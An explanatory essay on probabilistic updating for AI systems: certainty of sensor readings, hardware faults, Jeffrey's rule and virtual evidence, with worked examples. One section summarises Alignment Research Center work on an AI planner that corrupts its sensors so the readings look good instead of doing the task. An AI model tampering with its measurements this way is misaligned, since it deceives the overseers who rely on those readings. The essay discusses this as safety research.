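# Whether an AI system can treat its observations as certain: sensors, hardware faults and error-checking

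## The question and the ideas it rests on

A machine that reasons with probabilities assigns a degree of belief to each of many propositions and revises it as information comes in from devices such as a camera, a pressure gauge, a network link or a keyboard. These devices sometimes go wrong, and so does the computer itself. The questions are whether the machine may still treat some of its input as certain, by giving it probability 1, and what its designers should do about hardware that can fail unnoticed.

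Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, presents a debate between two characters. One, a "dogmatic probabilist", holds that every rational change of belief starts from an observation learned with certainty. The other speaks for the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who coined that unflattering name and called his own position radical probabilism. Jeffrey held that a rational change of belief need not rest on anything learned with certainty.

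The dogmatist looks at a piece of cloth in dim light, becomes 80% confident that it is red, and holds that the 80% must come from something he observed with certainty. Jeffrey asks what that could be. It cannot be the experience of looking at cloth, since the thing might not be cloth. Nor can it be the photons striking the retina or the response of the rods and cones, because nobody has detailed knowledge of either, and the retina processes its signals before the brain receives any. The optic nerve is noisy and the visual cortex processes the signal again, so an observation that was certain at one point would soon become only 99% or 90% certain. The dogmatist suspects that this describes human limitations rather than ideal reasoning. He provisionally grants that an agent with uncertain observations could still be rational, but he would never design an AI that way.

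A reader of the essay asked why an AI should be able to be certain of its observations at all, and Demski answered by continuing the dialogue between the two characters. The dogmatist's next speech combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

The boundary claim is that at some point between the world and the reasoner, the bits become direct observations. On this view, the camera and its cable may be unreliable, but the machine can still be certain of the bits it received through the cable. It then uses probabilistic inference to estimate what light struck the lens.

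The redundancy claim concerns faults inside the core system, the part of the machine that holds and updates its beliefs. On this view, designers should handle these faults below the level of the reasoning, for instance by running each computation on more than one piece of hardware and comparing the results.

The dogmatist justifies this division of labour with the intractability claim, which is that a core system could not reason about its own hardware failures because the calculation would be too large to carry out. He gives no argument for this claim. A natural one is that if each of n operations may have gone wrong, there are 2ⁿ patterns of error to consider, and a processor performs billions of operations a second.

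Jeffrey replies to the boundary claim that sensory observations can't be sharply separated from a machine's other propositions, because a reasoner is also unsure how its own unfinished calculations will come out (Demski calls this logical uncertainty). He answers the redundancy claim by saying that the error-checking must then count as part of the rational machinery. He never directly disputes the intractability claim, but he sketches a way for a machine to allow for its own errors that takes less computation. The machine would attach a confidence to each computation, raise it when other machines agree, and re-run the computation when the confidence really matters.

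The dogmatist points out that even a system that accepts uncertain evidence needs some boundary where incoming signals become evidence. Light does not arrive as a probability, and a camera would output one only if an engineer had designed it to. Jeffrey concedes this, and disputes only that the machine must represent the boundary internally with a special class of sensory propositions. The dogmatist in turn admits that he has no fully Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty. Demski's interest in radical probabilism comes from logical uncertainty and very little from bad sensors. In the discussion under the essay, he wrote that he liked Jeffrey's idea of removing the boundary but had not seen Jeffrey provide a way to do it. The existence of some boundary is therefore less controversial than it first appears, but it remains an open question how much a designer gains by making the input certain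 once it has crossed.

The claims also depend on one another less than they appear to in the dogmatist's speech. A designer can agree that the core system should take its readings as given and still doubt that duplicate hardware catches enough of the underlying faults. Even if an exact, operation-by-operation model of the hardware is intractable, a rough one may be feasible, and redundancy would then be one option among several.

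### Probability, evidence and certainty

The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that also belongs to A:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

Suppose that 20 of 100 mornings are wet and 80 are dry, and that 16 of the wet mornings and 16 of the dry ones begin with a cloudy sky. The probability of a wet morning is 0.2. The probability given a cloudy sky is 16/32, or 0.5.

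The probabilities 0.2 and 0.5 both belong to one fixed set of beliefs. Conditioning is the rule that turns the second number into the new belief once someone has looked at the sky. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the rule has two stages. First, the evidence E goes from some probability strictly between 0 and 1 to probability 1. Then every other proposition S takes the old value of P(S | E) as its new probability. Only the second stage is an inference. The first stage, which Jeffrey and the dogmatist disagree about, happens to the reasoner through an eye or a sensor.

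When is conditioning the right way to update? Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, gives an exact answer. Write p for the old beliefs and q for the new ones, with p(E) above zero. Then q comes from p by conditioning on E if and only if two things hold:

- q(E) = 1, so that the reasoner now fully believes E;
- q(H | E) = p(H | E) for every proposition H, so that E bears on everything else exactly as it did before.

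The second condition is called rigidity. To prove one direction, suppose q(E) = 1. Then q(H) = q(H | E), which equals p(H | E) by rigidity. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Richard Bradley likewise says that conditioning is appropriate when an interaction with the environment makes the agent certain of some proposition without changing the agent's conditional beliefs.

Jeffrey thinks that such occasions are rarer than most Bayesians suppose. He writes that the senses "are not telegraph lines" that deliver sentences for us to condition on. He borrows an example from the statisticians Diaconis and Zabell, in which a listener is about to hear a record of an actor reading Shakespeare. The listener knows that the actor is either Olivier or Gielgud but has no strong view about which. After a few words, the listener is about 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the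 sound justified the shift, but the listener could not describe them in a sentence, and would not recognise the immensely long sentence that did so. Jeffrey proposes a more general update for such cases, now called Jeffrey's rule, which moves a proposition to a new probability below 1. A related method, virtual evidence, requires only a likelihood ratio.

The example is weaker when the listener is a machine rather than a person. A computer that plays the same record stores the sound as a long string of numbers, and "the input was this string" is a definite proposition. This is the dogmatist's best reason for treating machine design differently from the psychology of listeners. But the computer would still need to know how probable that exact string is if Olivier is reading and how probable it is if Gielgud is, and the string does not supply those probabilities.

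It is often easier to follow an update in odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Conditioning then comes down to one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

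On the mornings above, a cloudy sky has probability 16/20 = 0.8 if the morning is wet and 16/80 = 0.2 if it is dry. The ratio is 4, so the odds of a wet morning go from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a probability of 0.5, as before.

A belief held at 99.9% has odds of 999 to 1, and contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 999 brings it to even odds. A belief held at 100% has infinite odds, which no finite ratio can reduce. The same result follows from the definition of conditional probability. If P(E) = 1, then P(E and F) = P(F) for any F, so P(E | F) = 1 for every F with positive probability. A reasoner that updates only by conditioning can never give up a certainty, so it matters greatly which proposition is assigned probability 1.

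### From the world to the core system

Several physical steps connect the pressure in a tank of gas to a computer's belief about it. The gas pushes on a diaphragm, the diaphragm moves an electrical contact, a circuit turns the contact's position into a bit, a cable carries the bit to the computer, and the computer stores it in memory, where the updating program can fetch it. The diaphragm, contact and circuit are the sensor, and the cable is the channel. The value that reaches the core system is the reading, which is distinct from the fact it is meant to indicate. To infer the fact from the reading, the core system needs an observation model, which specifies the probability of each reading given each state of the world and of the sensor.

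Whenever someone points out a weak link in this path, the dogmatist can define the observation as something further in. If the sensor is doubtful, the observation is what the sensor sent, and if the cable is doubtful too, it is what arrived. But a bit can still flip in memory after it arrives and before the program fetches it. One commenter on Demski's essay proposed the machinery that performs the update as a natural stopping place. He argued that if the message decays beyond that point, the machine is no longer a Bayesian updater. On this view, the observation stays certain despite a fault further in, but the machine runs a different procedure from the one its designers specified. Whether redundancy can prevent that is an engineering question.

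Engineers of dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech treats as synonyms. A fault is a defect or disturbance in a component, such as a worn contact or a particle that strikes a memory cell. It may cause an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. An error may cause a failure, which is wrong behaviour that affects the system's users or surroundings. Some errors have no such effect, because the program may overwrite a flipped bit before anything uses it, and a slightly wrong probability often leads to the same decision as the right one.

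Many errors crash the program or trigger an alarm from a memory check. Silent data corruption is a wrong result from the hardware with no error signal. A single stored probability shows why this is a problem for a system of beliefs. In the common 32-bit format for fractions, a computer stores 0.1 as roughly 1.6 × 2⁻⁴. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the value becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁷, which a simple check would catch because no probability exceeds 1. If the lowest bit of the exponent flips instead, 0.1 becomes 0.05, which is still a valid probability, so the core system would condition with it as it would with any other.

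### The pressure switch

A small example is enough to test most of the arguments. The pressure in a tank is high with probability 0.1 and otherwise low. A switch on the tank reads "high" exactly when the pressure is high, unless the switch is stuck, when it always reads "high". It is stuck with probability 0.05, independently of the pressure. The core system has a correct model of this setup and receives a single bit.

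Because the two uncertainties are independent, their probabilities multiply, and there are four possible situations:

| Pressure | Switch | Probability before any reading | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | working | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | "high" |
| high | stuck | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | "high" |
| low | working | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | "low" |
| low | stuck | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | "high" |

The last column is the observation model. It involves no chance, because the pressure and the condition of the switch completely determine the reading. In the second row, the switch has a fault but the reading is still correct. The fault leads to an error only in the fourth row, and if the core system then opens a relief valve on a tank at low pressure, that is a failure.

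When the bit for "high" arrives, the system might assign probability 1 to the proposition that the switch gave the reading "high", or to the proposition that the pressure is high. The dogmatist's boundary claim supports only the first.

The table has four rows because it allows for two things that can vary. It could easily include a cable that sometimes turns "low" into "high" by adding a few more rows. It also has no row for a processor that multiplies 0.9 by 0.05 and stores 0.45 instead of 0.045, and on the dogmatist's view it should not have one.

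## Being certain of a reading while unsure of the world

The dogmatist's case for certain observations starts from the fact that the updating program fetches one definite value, "high" or "low", and computes with it, whatever has happened to the switch or the cable.

The next step in the argument is to distinguish the arrival of that value from its meaning. The core system can assign probabilities in advance to both "the pressure is high" and "the message 'high' arrived", so its designer can have it condition on the message's arrival.

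The argument also assumes that the observation model can account for every fault upstream of the core system. A stuck switch, a damaged cable or a bug in the driver software can mislead the core system only by changing which message arrives. Once the designer has included the probability of each such change in the model, a message from an unreliable source already counts for less. If the core system also treated the message's arrival as uncertain, it would count the same fault twice.

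These premises don't guarantee that the model's probabilities are right, and they don't cover faults that occur after the program fetches the value.

In the tank example, three of the four situations produce the reading "high", and their probabilities add up to 0.095 + 0.005 + 0.045 = 0.145. The pressure is high in situations with a total probability of 0.1. Conditioning on the reading therefore gives

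P(pressure high | reading "high") = 0.1 / 0.145 ≈ 0.69.

The odds of high pressure start at 1 to 9. The reading has probability 1 if the pressure is high and 0.05 if it is low, so the likelihood ratio is 20 and the new odds are 20 to 9. The reading also raises the probability of a stuck switch from 0.05 to 0.05 / 0.145, or about 0.34. The core system is then certain of the reading but much less confident than before in the switch that produced it.

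Now add a line between the switch and the computer that flips 1 bit in 100, in either direction. If the pressure is high, "high" arrives with probability 0.99. If the pressure is low, "high" arrives when a stuck switch sends it and the line leaves it alone, or when a working switch sends "low" and the line flips it: 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.059. The result is

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.059) ≈ 0.65.

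A core system that treated the reading as fact would instead assign high pressure a probability of 1. With a prior of 0.1 and this equipment, it would be wrong in about 35% of the cases where it received "high".

If a second "high" arrives over the same line while the pressure and the switch stay the same, the probability rises from 0.65 back to 0.69. Further messages can't raise it higher, because repetition makes a flipped bit a less likely explanation, but a stuck switch would send "high" every time.

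### Filters and decision models in robotics

Robots commonly use this method to track their position and surroundings. In a Bayes filter, the robot holds a probability b(x) for each possible state x of itself and its environment. After an action u, it predicts the next state x′:

b⁻(x′) = Σₓ P(x′ | x, u) b(x).

When the sensor delivers a value z, it corrects the prediction:

b⁺(x′) = P(z | x′) b⁻(x′) / Σᵧ P(z | y) b⁻(y).

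The correction step conditions on z. The formula treats z as a known number, without allowing for the possibility that a different number arrived, and P(z | x′) captures all the doubt about the sensor. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to estimate quantities such as position and speed, does the same two steps with bell-shaped distributions.

A partially observable Markov decision process extends the scheme from belief to action. It consists of states, actions, observations, rewards, the probabilities of moving between states and the probabilities of each observation in each state. The agent receives each observation exactly but never receives the state. It chooses its actions according to the beliefs it forms from the observations.

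The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, shows why a designer would arrive at this arrangement. He imagines a robot built to find mushrooms, tennis balls or landmines. A red cube under white light and a white cube under red light can produce the same visual signal, so the robot can't simply read the facts off the signal. The better design specifies the probability of each signal given the state of the world, and lets the robot revise even that probability as it learns. If the designer instead fixed the probability of each possible cause given the signal, the robot would lose what it had learned earlier. Suppose that other evidence has already reduced the probability of high pressure in the tank to 0.01. A rule that assigns 0.69 after every "high" reading ignores that evidence, while the likelihood ratio of 20 gives odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of about 0.17.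 Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, describes adding variables for incoming signals as the standard solution in artificial intelligence.

The arrangement still depends on a good choice of states. Many simple filters assume that sensor errors are independent from one reading to the next. If a designer assumes this of the pressure switch and makes x the pressure alone, each "high" multiplies the odds by 20. The probability reaches 0.69 after one reading, 0.98 after two and 0.999 after three. If x also includes the condition of the switch, the probability stays at 0.69, because a switch that is stuck now will still be stuck at the next reading. Both filters correctly treat the same readings as certain, so the false confidence comes entirely from the first filter's observation model.

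### What probability 1 costs

Conditioning can never lower a probability of 1, so a designer should give it only to propositions that the system will never need to take back. Suppose the tank has a second gauge, independent of the switch, that gives the wrong reading 1 time in 100. The switch has read "high" over a perfect line, and the core system assigns high pressure a probability of 0.69. The gauge then reads "low". The odds of high pressure go from 20:9 to 20:891, and its probability falls to about 0.02. A core system that had conditioned on "the pressure is high" would keep that probability at 1, however many "low" readings followed.

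Certainty about the world can also make the next update impossible. Suppose the core system has become certain of high pressure, and the switch then sends "low" over its perfect line. The model gives this message probability zero at high pressure, and the formula for conditioning divides by that probability. Depending on the software, the program may stop with an error or carry on with a meaningless value.

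A designer who conditions only on readings can still have this problem, because a zero in the observation model has the same effect. In the original table, "low" appears only when the pressure is low and the switch works, so one "low" makes the core system permanently certain of both. With the imperfect line in the model, the same reading leaves a probability of about 0.001 that the pressure is high, which later evidence can raise. The defence therefore requires both certainty about the reading and an observation model that gives every reading a nonzero probability in every state that might matter.

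Michael Rescorla notes in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* that scientists and statisticians usually condition on propositions about the external world, such as the reading on an ammeter, the result of a carbon dating measurement or the distribution of fossils. Any of these propositions can be false, and conditioning on a false one produces what he calls misplaced certainty. He lists robotics among the fields where this happens. Many textbook statements of conditioning assume that the evidence is true, and Rescorla argues that they therefore omit cases practitioners need to cover. The arithmetic is the same for true and false evidence, so a program cannot detect from the calculation alone that its evidence is false.

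A system that is certain of a reading also needs to keep track of when it arrived. In an example from Schwarz, a robot moving towards a wall receives a signal indicating a distance of 5 metres and, a moment later, one indicating 4 metres. It should not conclude that the wall is at both distances, or that the earlier signal was faulty. Schwarz has the robot replace its certainty that a signal is arriving now with certainty that it arrived one step ago. Conditioning can't make that change, so the robot needs a separate operation to keep track of time. Only a proposition that states when the signal arrived is a candidate for permanent certainty, and even then the robot may need a way to respond if it later discovers a fault in the source.

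### Is there a place where the reading is certain?

In the dialogue, Jeffrey objects that every stage of perception, from the retina to the visual cortex, passes on a processed and noisy estimate, so the data is not certain at any stage.

The defence still works if the input has been processed, since a device's guess is also a definite value. When an image classifier outputs "stop sign", it is guessing about the road, but the core system can be certain of the output and use the observation model to account for how often such outputs are wrong. Schwarz expects any practical system to process its input first. An eye with a million receptors, each of which distinguishes ten kinds of light, has 10 to the power of 1,000,000 possible patterns of activity, far too many to store a response to each. The processed result then replaces the raw signal, and its effect should still depend on earlier beliefs.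 For example, an animal that left a snake-shaped stick in the grass and sees something snake-like when it returns should conclude that the stick is still there.

Noise is harder to deal with. Suppose a bit passes through ten stages and each flips it with probability 0.01. The final value matches the original only about 91% of the time. If all ten stages lie between the pressure switch and the program, the designer can treat them as one unreliable line. A reading of "high" then gives a probability of 0.43 for high pressure, compared with 0.65 for a single stage. The core system can still be certain of the value that arrived, but only because the noisy stages end before the program, and on Jeffrey's account the noisy stages in a brain never end.

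The reply, from the previous section, is that the updating machinery has its own boundary, and a machine whose message decays beyond it is no longer conditioning. Suppose the program reads "high" when it looks up the joint probability of the message and each pressure, and gets 0.1 for high pressure and 0.045 for low. The stored bit then flips, so the program reads "low" when it looks up the total to divide by, 0.855. The new probabilities are 0.12 for high pressure and 0.05 for low, which add up to 0.17 instead of 1, so no observation could justify them.

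If the bit had flipped before the program first used it, every step would have used the same wrong value. The program would have made a valid update on a misleading message, and the observation model could have allowed for that. This suggests placing the boundary more exactly, at the last point through which every use of the reading passes. A programmer can create such a point by having the program fetch the value once and work from that copy. A brain may not have one, because different regions may work from different copies of a signal. Jeffrey's objection is therefore stronger as a description of people than as a limit on machine design.

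Rescorla argues for a related requirement, that an agent should condition on a proposition only if becoming certain of it accounts for the whole change from the old beliefs to the new ones. He notes that a bump on the head or a mind-altering pill can change beliefs too. The equivalent in a machine is a bit that flips in the stored probabilities during an update. His rule doesn't cover that case, so it gives no guidance for a machine whose core is faulty, which is less than the dogmatist might want.

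Rescorla also gives an example of why a trivial certainty is not enough. A vase is blue with probability 1/4, green with probability 1/4 and some other colour with probability 1/2. Someone has also tossed a fair coin. An observer then glimpses the vase in dim light and becomes certain that it is blue or green, and 99% confident that it is green. The probability that the vase is green and the coin landed heads should now be 0.495. Conditioning only on "blue or green" gives 0.25, because that certainty leaves out most of what the glimpse conveyed. Jeffrey makes this complaint in the dialogue when the dogmatist retreats to being certain that he had some experience. A machine can avoid the problem if the proposition it is certain of records the entire message.

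Hans Reichenbach denied that statements about physical objects, or even about one's own impressions, could be certain, and concluded, "There is no Archimedean point of absolute certainty left". In *The Projective Construction of the World on the Concreta Basis*, he describes a walker on a moor at dusk who sees a strange little man with a bag, comes closer and finds a juniper bush. Reichenbach holds that people observe concrete things and only infer their impressions from them. On his account, the human counterpart of a reading is a conclusion, which the walker might reach only after discovering the bush. A machine's designers, by contrast, decide in advance which stored values are its readings.

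### Schwarz's imaginary propositions

To condition on messages, the core system needs probabilities for them. Schwarz thinks it can have these without the beliefs about its own wiring that they seem to require. On this view, Schwarz's mushroom-hunting robot needs only a distinct label for each signal it can receive. The label need not describe anything, so the robot doesn't need opinions about the complicated electrochemical events in its eye.

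His construction takes the set of possible worlds, which are the ways the environment could be as far as the robot's beliefs distinguish them, and pairs each world w with each label i. The robot spreads its probability over the pairs ⟨w, i⟩. A proposition about the world corresponds to a set of worlds, and Schwarz calls it real. A proposition about the labels alone is imaginary, by analogy with imaginary numbers. When a signal S arrives, the robot becomes certain of the corresponding imaginary proposition, ρ(S), and updates every other proposition A by ordinary conditioning:

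new P(A) = old P(A | ρ(S)).

For the pressure switch, the designer could call the two inputs "A" and "B" instead of "high" and "low". If "A" had the same probability in each of the four situations as "high" did, the result would still be 0.69.

Schwarz applies the model to a tablecloth in dim light. The robot initially thinks red, green and blue are equally probable. The label for its visual signal has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. Conditioning on the label gives green a probability of 1/2 and the other two colours 1/4 each. A second look from the same position changes very little, because the robot already expects the same label whatever the colour. If it applied the original likelihoods again as though the looks were independent, the probability of green would rise to 2/3. Beliefs about the colour alone don't determine whether the second look is independent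 of the first, so the belief space also needs a record of the earlier signal and an expectation about the next one.

The model preserves much of the dogmatist's position. The robot has a definite input and updates by conditioning on it, and the effect of the input depends on background beliefs that the robot can learn. Its designers can also replace the photoreceptors with a different type and adjust only the mapping ρ from signals to labels. The model also preserves much of Jeffrey's position. No proposition about the world becomes certain. Beliefs about the world typically move to intermediate values, as his rule for uncertain evidence describes, and the label explains where those values come from.

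But the propositions the robot is certain of no longer carry any information about the world. On Schwarz's preferred interpretation, they don't need to be true or false, and their probabilities encode how the robot is disposed to change its real beliefs when signals arrive. The robot can therefore safely be certain of them, but they can't serve as the foundation of knowledge that older empiricists wanted. Everything the robot concludes depends on its prior links between labels and worlds, and the formal model doesn't ensure that these links are sensible. With strange enough priors, a robot could take the sight of a red litmus strip as strong evidence that the strip is blue. Schwarz also acknowledges that exact conditioning over such a large space is often intractable, so a working robot would have to approximate it.

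A reader of Schwarz's blog asked why he did not simply say that people are certain of their experiences. Schwarz answered that experiences are plausibly neurochemical events in the brain, and that nobody becomes certain of detailed neurochemistry by opening their eyes. A machine can likewise be certain of a reading without being certain of the hardware events behind it. This is inconvenient when, for example, a core system has to diagnose a worn memory cell, because it needs to connect the reading with the cell that stored it. Schwarz's labels have no logical connection with propositions about hardware, so the designer must supply the connection as further probabilities. A fault that strikes after the label has arrived is as much of a problem for his robot as for any other machine that updates by conditioning.

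### Tampering that leaves the readings normal

Suppose someone disconnects the tank and plays back a recording of normal readings. If the imitation is perfect, every sequence of readings is as probable with tampering as without it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so if the odds of tampering start at 1 to 999, they will still be 1 to 999 after a million readings. The core system is right to be certain of each reading, but the readings contain no information about whether someone has tampered with the line.

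This case doesn't refute the defence, because no other way of updating could learn more from the same input. Being 99% confident in the readings instead of 100% would make no difference, since the values did arrive exactly as recorded. The core system needs evidence from somewhere else. Suppose either tampering is concealing high pressure or the tank is normal and at low pressure, with odds of 1 to 999. A gauge that the tamperer can't reach, and that errs 1 time in 100, reads "high". The probability of tampering rises from 0.1% to 9%. If a second independent gauge also reads "high", it rises to 91%. If the tamperer controls the gauges too, even a hundred of them would provide no evidence. And if the designer left tampering out of the observation model, its probability is zero and no gauge can raise it.

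The problem becomes more serious when an AI system chooses its actions by predicting what the sensors will show. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, examines this situation. Suppose that out of a million plans, 10 would achieve the intended goal and 990 would corrupt the sensors to show the same readings. A planner that picks at random among the plans with good predicted readings will choose tampering 99% of the time. Tampering may be rare in ordinary operation, but a search for good readings will find it whenever it is easier than doing the task.

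A reasoner with the right probabilities would expect this and distrust the chosen plan. ARC worries that a powerful predictor might forecast the readings correctly without containing any usable way to tell the two kinds of plan apart. It compares this to Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a random smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and almost every number that passes is prime, but a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which passes because its prime factors are all different and subtracting one from any of them gives a divisor of 560. Someone who defined "prime" as passing the test, then searched for a "prime" with a property that is rare among real primes, could easily end up with a Carmichael number.

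Mathematicians have better tests that detect Carmichael numbers, and ARC knows of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms are impossible to distinguish efficiently. But it sees no obvious way to derive the better tests automatically from Fermat's test. ARC estimates perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

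ARC also considers adding many redundant sensors and studying how each could be compromised, until tampering is harder than the intended task. It thinks this could help, especially if other AI systems assist the defenders, but is uneasy about relying on it because safety would then depend on the defenders keeping a physical advantage over systems that would tamper if they could. The approach also depends on what counts as a reading. If a reading is the value stored in a datacenter, whoever controls the datacenter can produce any reading.

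The dogmatist's method of moving the observation inward has a similar drawback. Each step towards the core makes it easier to be certain of the observation, but adds another place upstream where someone could alter it. If a system only forms beliefs, its observation model can in principle account for such tampering. But a system whose goal is to receive the reading "low" can meet that goal by changing the reading at the boundary, without lowering the pressure in the tank.

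## Updating when the evidence itself is uncertain

Sometimes a core system receives a definite message but has no observation model for it. For example, a camera module might report only that a cloth is probably red, or a quick heuristic might indicate that a large number is probably prime. If nobody knows how probable such a message is in each state of the world, the core system can't condition on it. Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence are the two main methods for these cases.

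### Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence

Suppose someone glimpses a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. Write A for "the cloth is red", c for its new probability and B for any other proposition. Jeffrey's rule is

P_new(B) = c P(B | A) + (1 − c) P(B | not A).

If the cloth came from either a hotel or a restaurant, B might be "it came from the hotel". If B has probability 0.9 when the cloth is red and 0.2 when it isn't, its probability after the glimpse is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. When c is 1, the second term disappears and the rule becomes ordinary conditioning. When the observer distinguishes several colours, the rule has one term for each.

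The rule follows from rigidity. Any coherent set of new beliefs satisfies the same equation with the new conditional probabilities, and rigidity lets us replace those with the old ones. If the glimpse also revealed part of the hotel's crest, the probability of "hotel" given "red" would change, and 0.76 would be wrong. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Bradley argues that conditional beliefs can change without the agent having learned a fact that explains the change. He therefore regards rules of this kind as tools in the "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference.

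Virtual evidence comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, which represent a set of beliefs as a graph of linked variables. The user of this method supplies only a likelihood ratio λ, as if some unnamed piece of evidence were λ times more probable when A is true than when it is false:

P_new(A) = λ P(A) / (λ P(A) + P(not A)).

Updating with a likelihood ratio doesn't require describing the evidence or saying how probable it was beforehand. A ratio of 4 raises the probability that the cloth is red from 0.5 to 0.8, or from 0.2 to 0.5. Jeffrey's rule with c = 0.8 gives 0.8 from either starting point.

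This makes virtual evidence convenient for combining opinions. In Demski's example, two friends examine an artefact that might come from ancient aliens. The metallurgist thinks her test results are four times as probable if the artefact is terrestrial as if it is alien, and the anthropologist thinks its style is only half as probable if it is terrestrial. The two ratios multiply to 2:1, so someone who began at 3:1 in favour of a terrestrial origin should end at 6:1, as long as the two judgments are independent of each other and of whatever led to the 3:1.

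### The order of updates

Propositions A and B each have probability 0.5. They tend to be true or false together, with probability 0.4 that both are true and 0.4 that both are false. One source then supports B and another supports A. The table compares Jeffrey's rule, which moves B to 0.6 and then A to 0.6, with virtual evidence of 3:2 for each proposition.

| Situation | At the start | B moved to 0.6 | Then A moved to 0.6 | Virtual evidence for both |
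|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.514 | 0.563 |
| A only | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| B only | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| neither | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.291 | 0.250 |

Under Jeffrey's rule, A finishes at 0.6 and B at 0.623. In the reverse order, B finishes at 0.6 and A at 0.623. Virtual evidence gives 0.656 for both in either order, because multiplication doesn't depend on order.

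The difference arises at the second step. Moving B to 0.6 has already raised A to 0.56, because the two are positively correlated. Moving A from 0.56 to 0.6 requires a likelihood ratio of only about 1.18, whereas moving it from 0.5 would have required 1.5. The second source therefore has less influence than if it had come first.

The effect is greater when both updates concern the same proposition. If one source moves the probability of A to 0.6 and the next moves it to 0.7, the result is 0.7 and the first source has no influence. If both sources are instead treated as virtual evidence, with likelihood ratios of 3:2 and 7:3, together they move the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.78.

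Replacing the earlier belief is sometimes what a designer wants. In *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, Jacobs (2019) mentions systems of several agents in which one agent has to adopt another's belief about a shared variable, and Jeffrey's rule does that. He also suggests that order effects could suit a model of human thought, because "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice" evokes a different picture from the same two sentences reversed. But in a core system with two sensors on a network, the system's beliefs would then depend on which sensor's packet arrived first.

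### What "80% sure" means

The two methods are closer than these results suggest. Chan and Darwiche unified them in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (2003). In a later version, which Jacobs quotes, they write that the methods differ in how they specify the evidence. Jeffrey's rule requires the effect of the evidence on the belief, which depends on both the strength of the evidence and the earlier belief, while Pearl's method requires only the strength. Anyone who knows the earlier belief can convert between the two, because the strength is the new odds divided by the old. Raising the probability of "red" from 0.5 to 0.8 takes a ratio of 4, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 takes a ratio of 16.

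Problems arise when someone receives a number without knowing whether it is an updated probability or a likelihood ratio. In Jacobs's example, 1% of people have a disease. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't, so the chance of disease is about 15% after a positive result and about 0.1% after a negative one. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive. Jeffrey's rule treats 80% as the updated probability of a positive result and gives 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 12%. Pearl's method treats it as a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20 and gives about 3%.

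The gap arises because only about 6% of results are positive. A ratio of 4 raises the probability of a positive result from 6% to 20%, and putting 20% into Jeffrey's rule gives 3% again. So 12% is right if the reader is still 80% sure after allowing for how rare positives are, and 3% is right if the reader means only that the mark on the strip looks four times more like a positive than a negative. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting beliefs to fit a new state of affairs and Pearl's as improving them with extra evidence, but he admits that this guidance is still vague.

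A camera module that reports "red, 80%" presents the same choice. Its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 if its calculation assumed that half of all cloths are red, and 16 if it assumed that a fifth are. A core system can't recover the strength of the evidence from the report without that assumption.

Munk, Mead and Wood (2023), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, studied how to choose an update rule for programs that infer hidden quantities from a probabilistic model. They use the example of a student who drops a ball to measure gravity and records a fall time of 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. If the entry describes where the true time probably lies, they recommend Jeffrey's rule. If it means that the stopwatch showed exactly 0.5 and that such readings scatter around the true time, they recommend virtual evidence. They reserve a more recent method,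 distributional evidence, for a statement about how the observed values are distributed when the hidden quantity is held fixed, as when the student drops the ball many times and summarises the spread.

Their experiments show that the choice of method matters a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others. In one experiment, both the prior and the uncertain report were bell curves. When the prior was centred on −10 and the report on 2, each with a standard deviation of 2, the three methods gave very different answers. When a broad prior was centred on 0 and a precise report on 2, the answers were indistinguishable. The ball experiment was set up so that virtual evidence was the correct method. Virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule both gave ranges that comfortably included the true value of gravity, but distributional evidence almost excluded it. In a simulation of a planet transiting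 a distant star, Jeffrey's rule was the appropriate method. It gave a significantly different orbital period from the other two, although all three agreed on the orbit's other properties.

Munk and colleagues also prove that Jeffrey's rule can contradict the model it is meant to update. Suppose the model predicts the fall time with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds, and every report leaves it with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds. The reports would then make the fall time less certain on average, which can't happen if the reports and the model belong to one consistent set of probabilities. Virtual evidence never has this problem, because it only adds a variable that depends on the existing ones. They add in an appendix that when two pieces of virtual evidence are incompatible, the model assigns the combination zero probability, which may alert the user to a mistake in the model. Under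 Jeffrey's rule, the later piece can overwrite the earlier one.

Virtual evidence also generally takes less computation. A program that uses Jeffrey's rule has to infer the hidden quantity separately for many possible values of the observation and average the results, while virtual evidence requires a single inference. Munk and colleagues suggest using virtual evidence first when time is short, then checking the result with the appropriate method.

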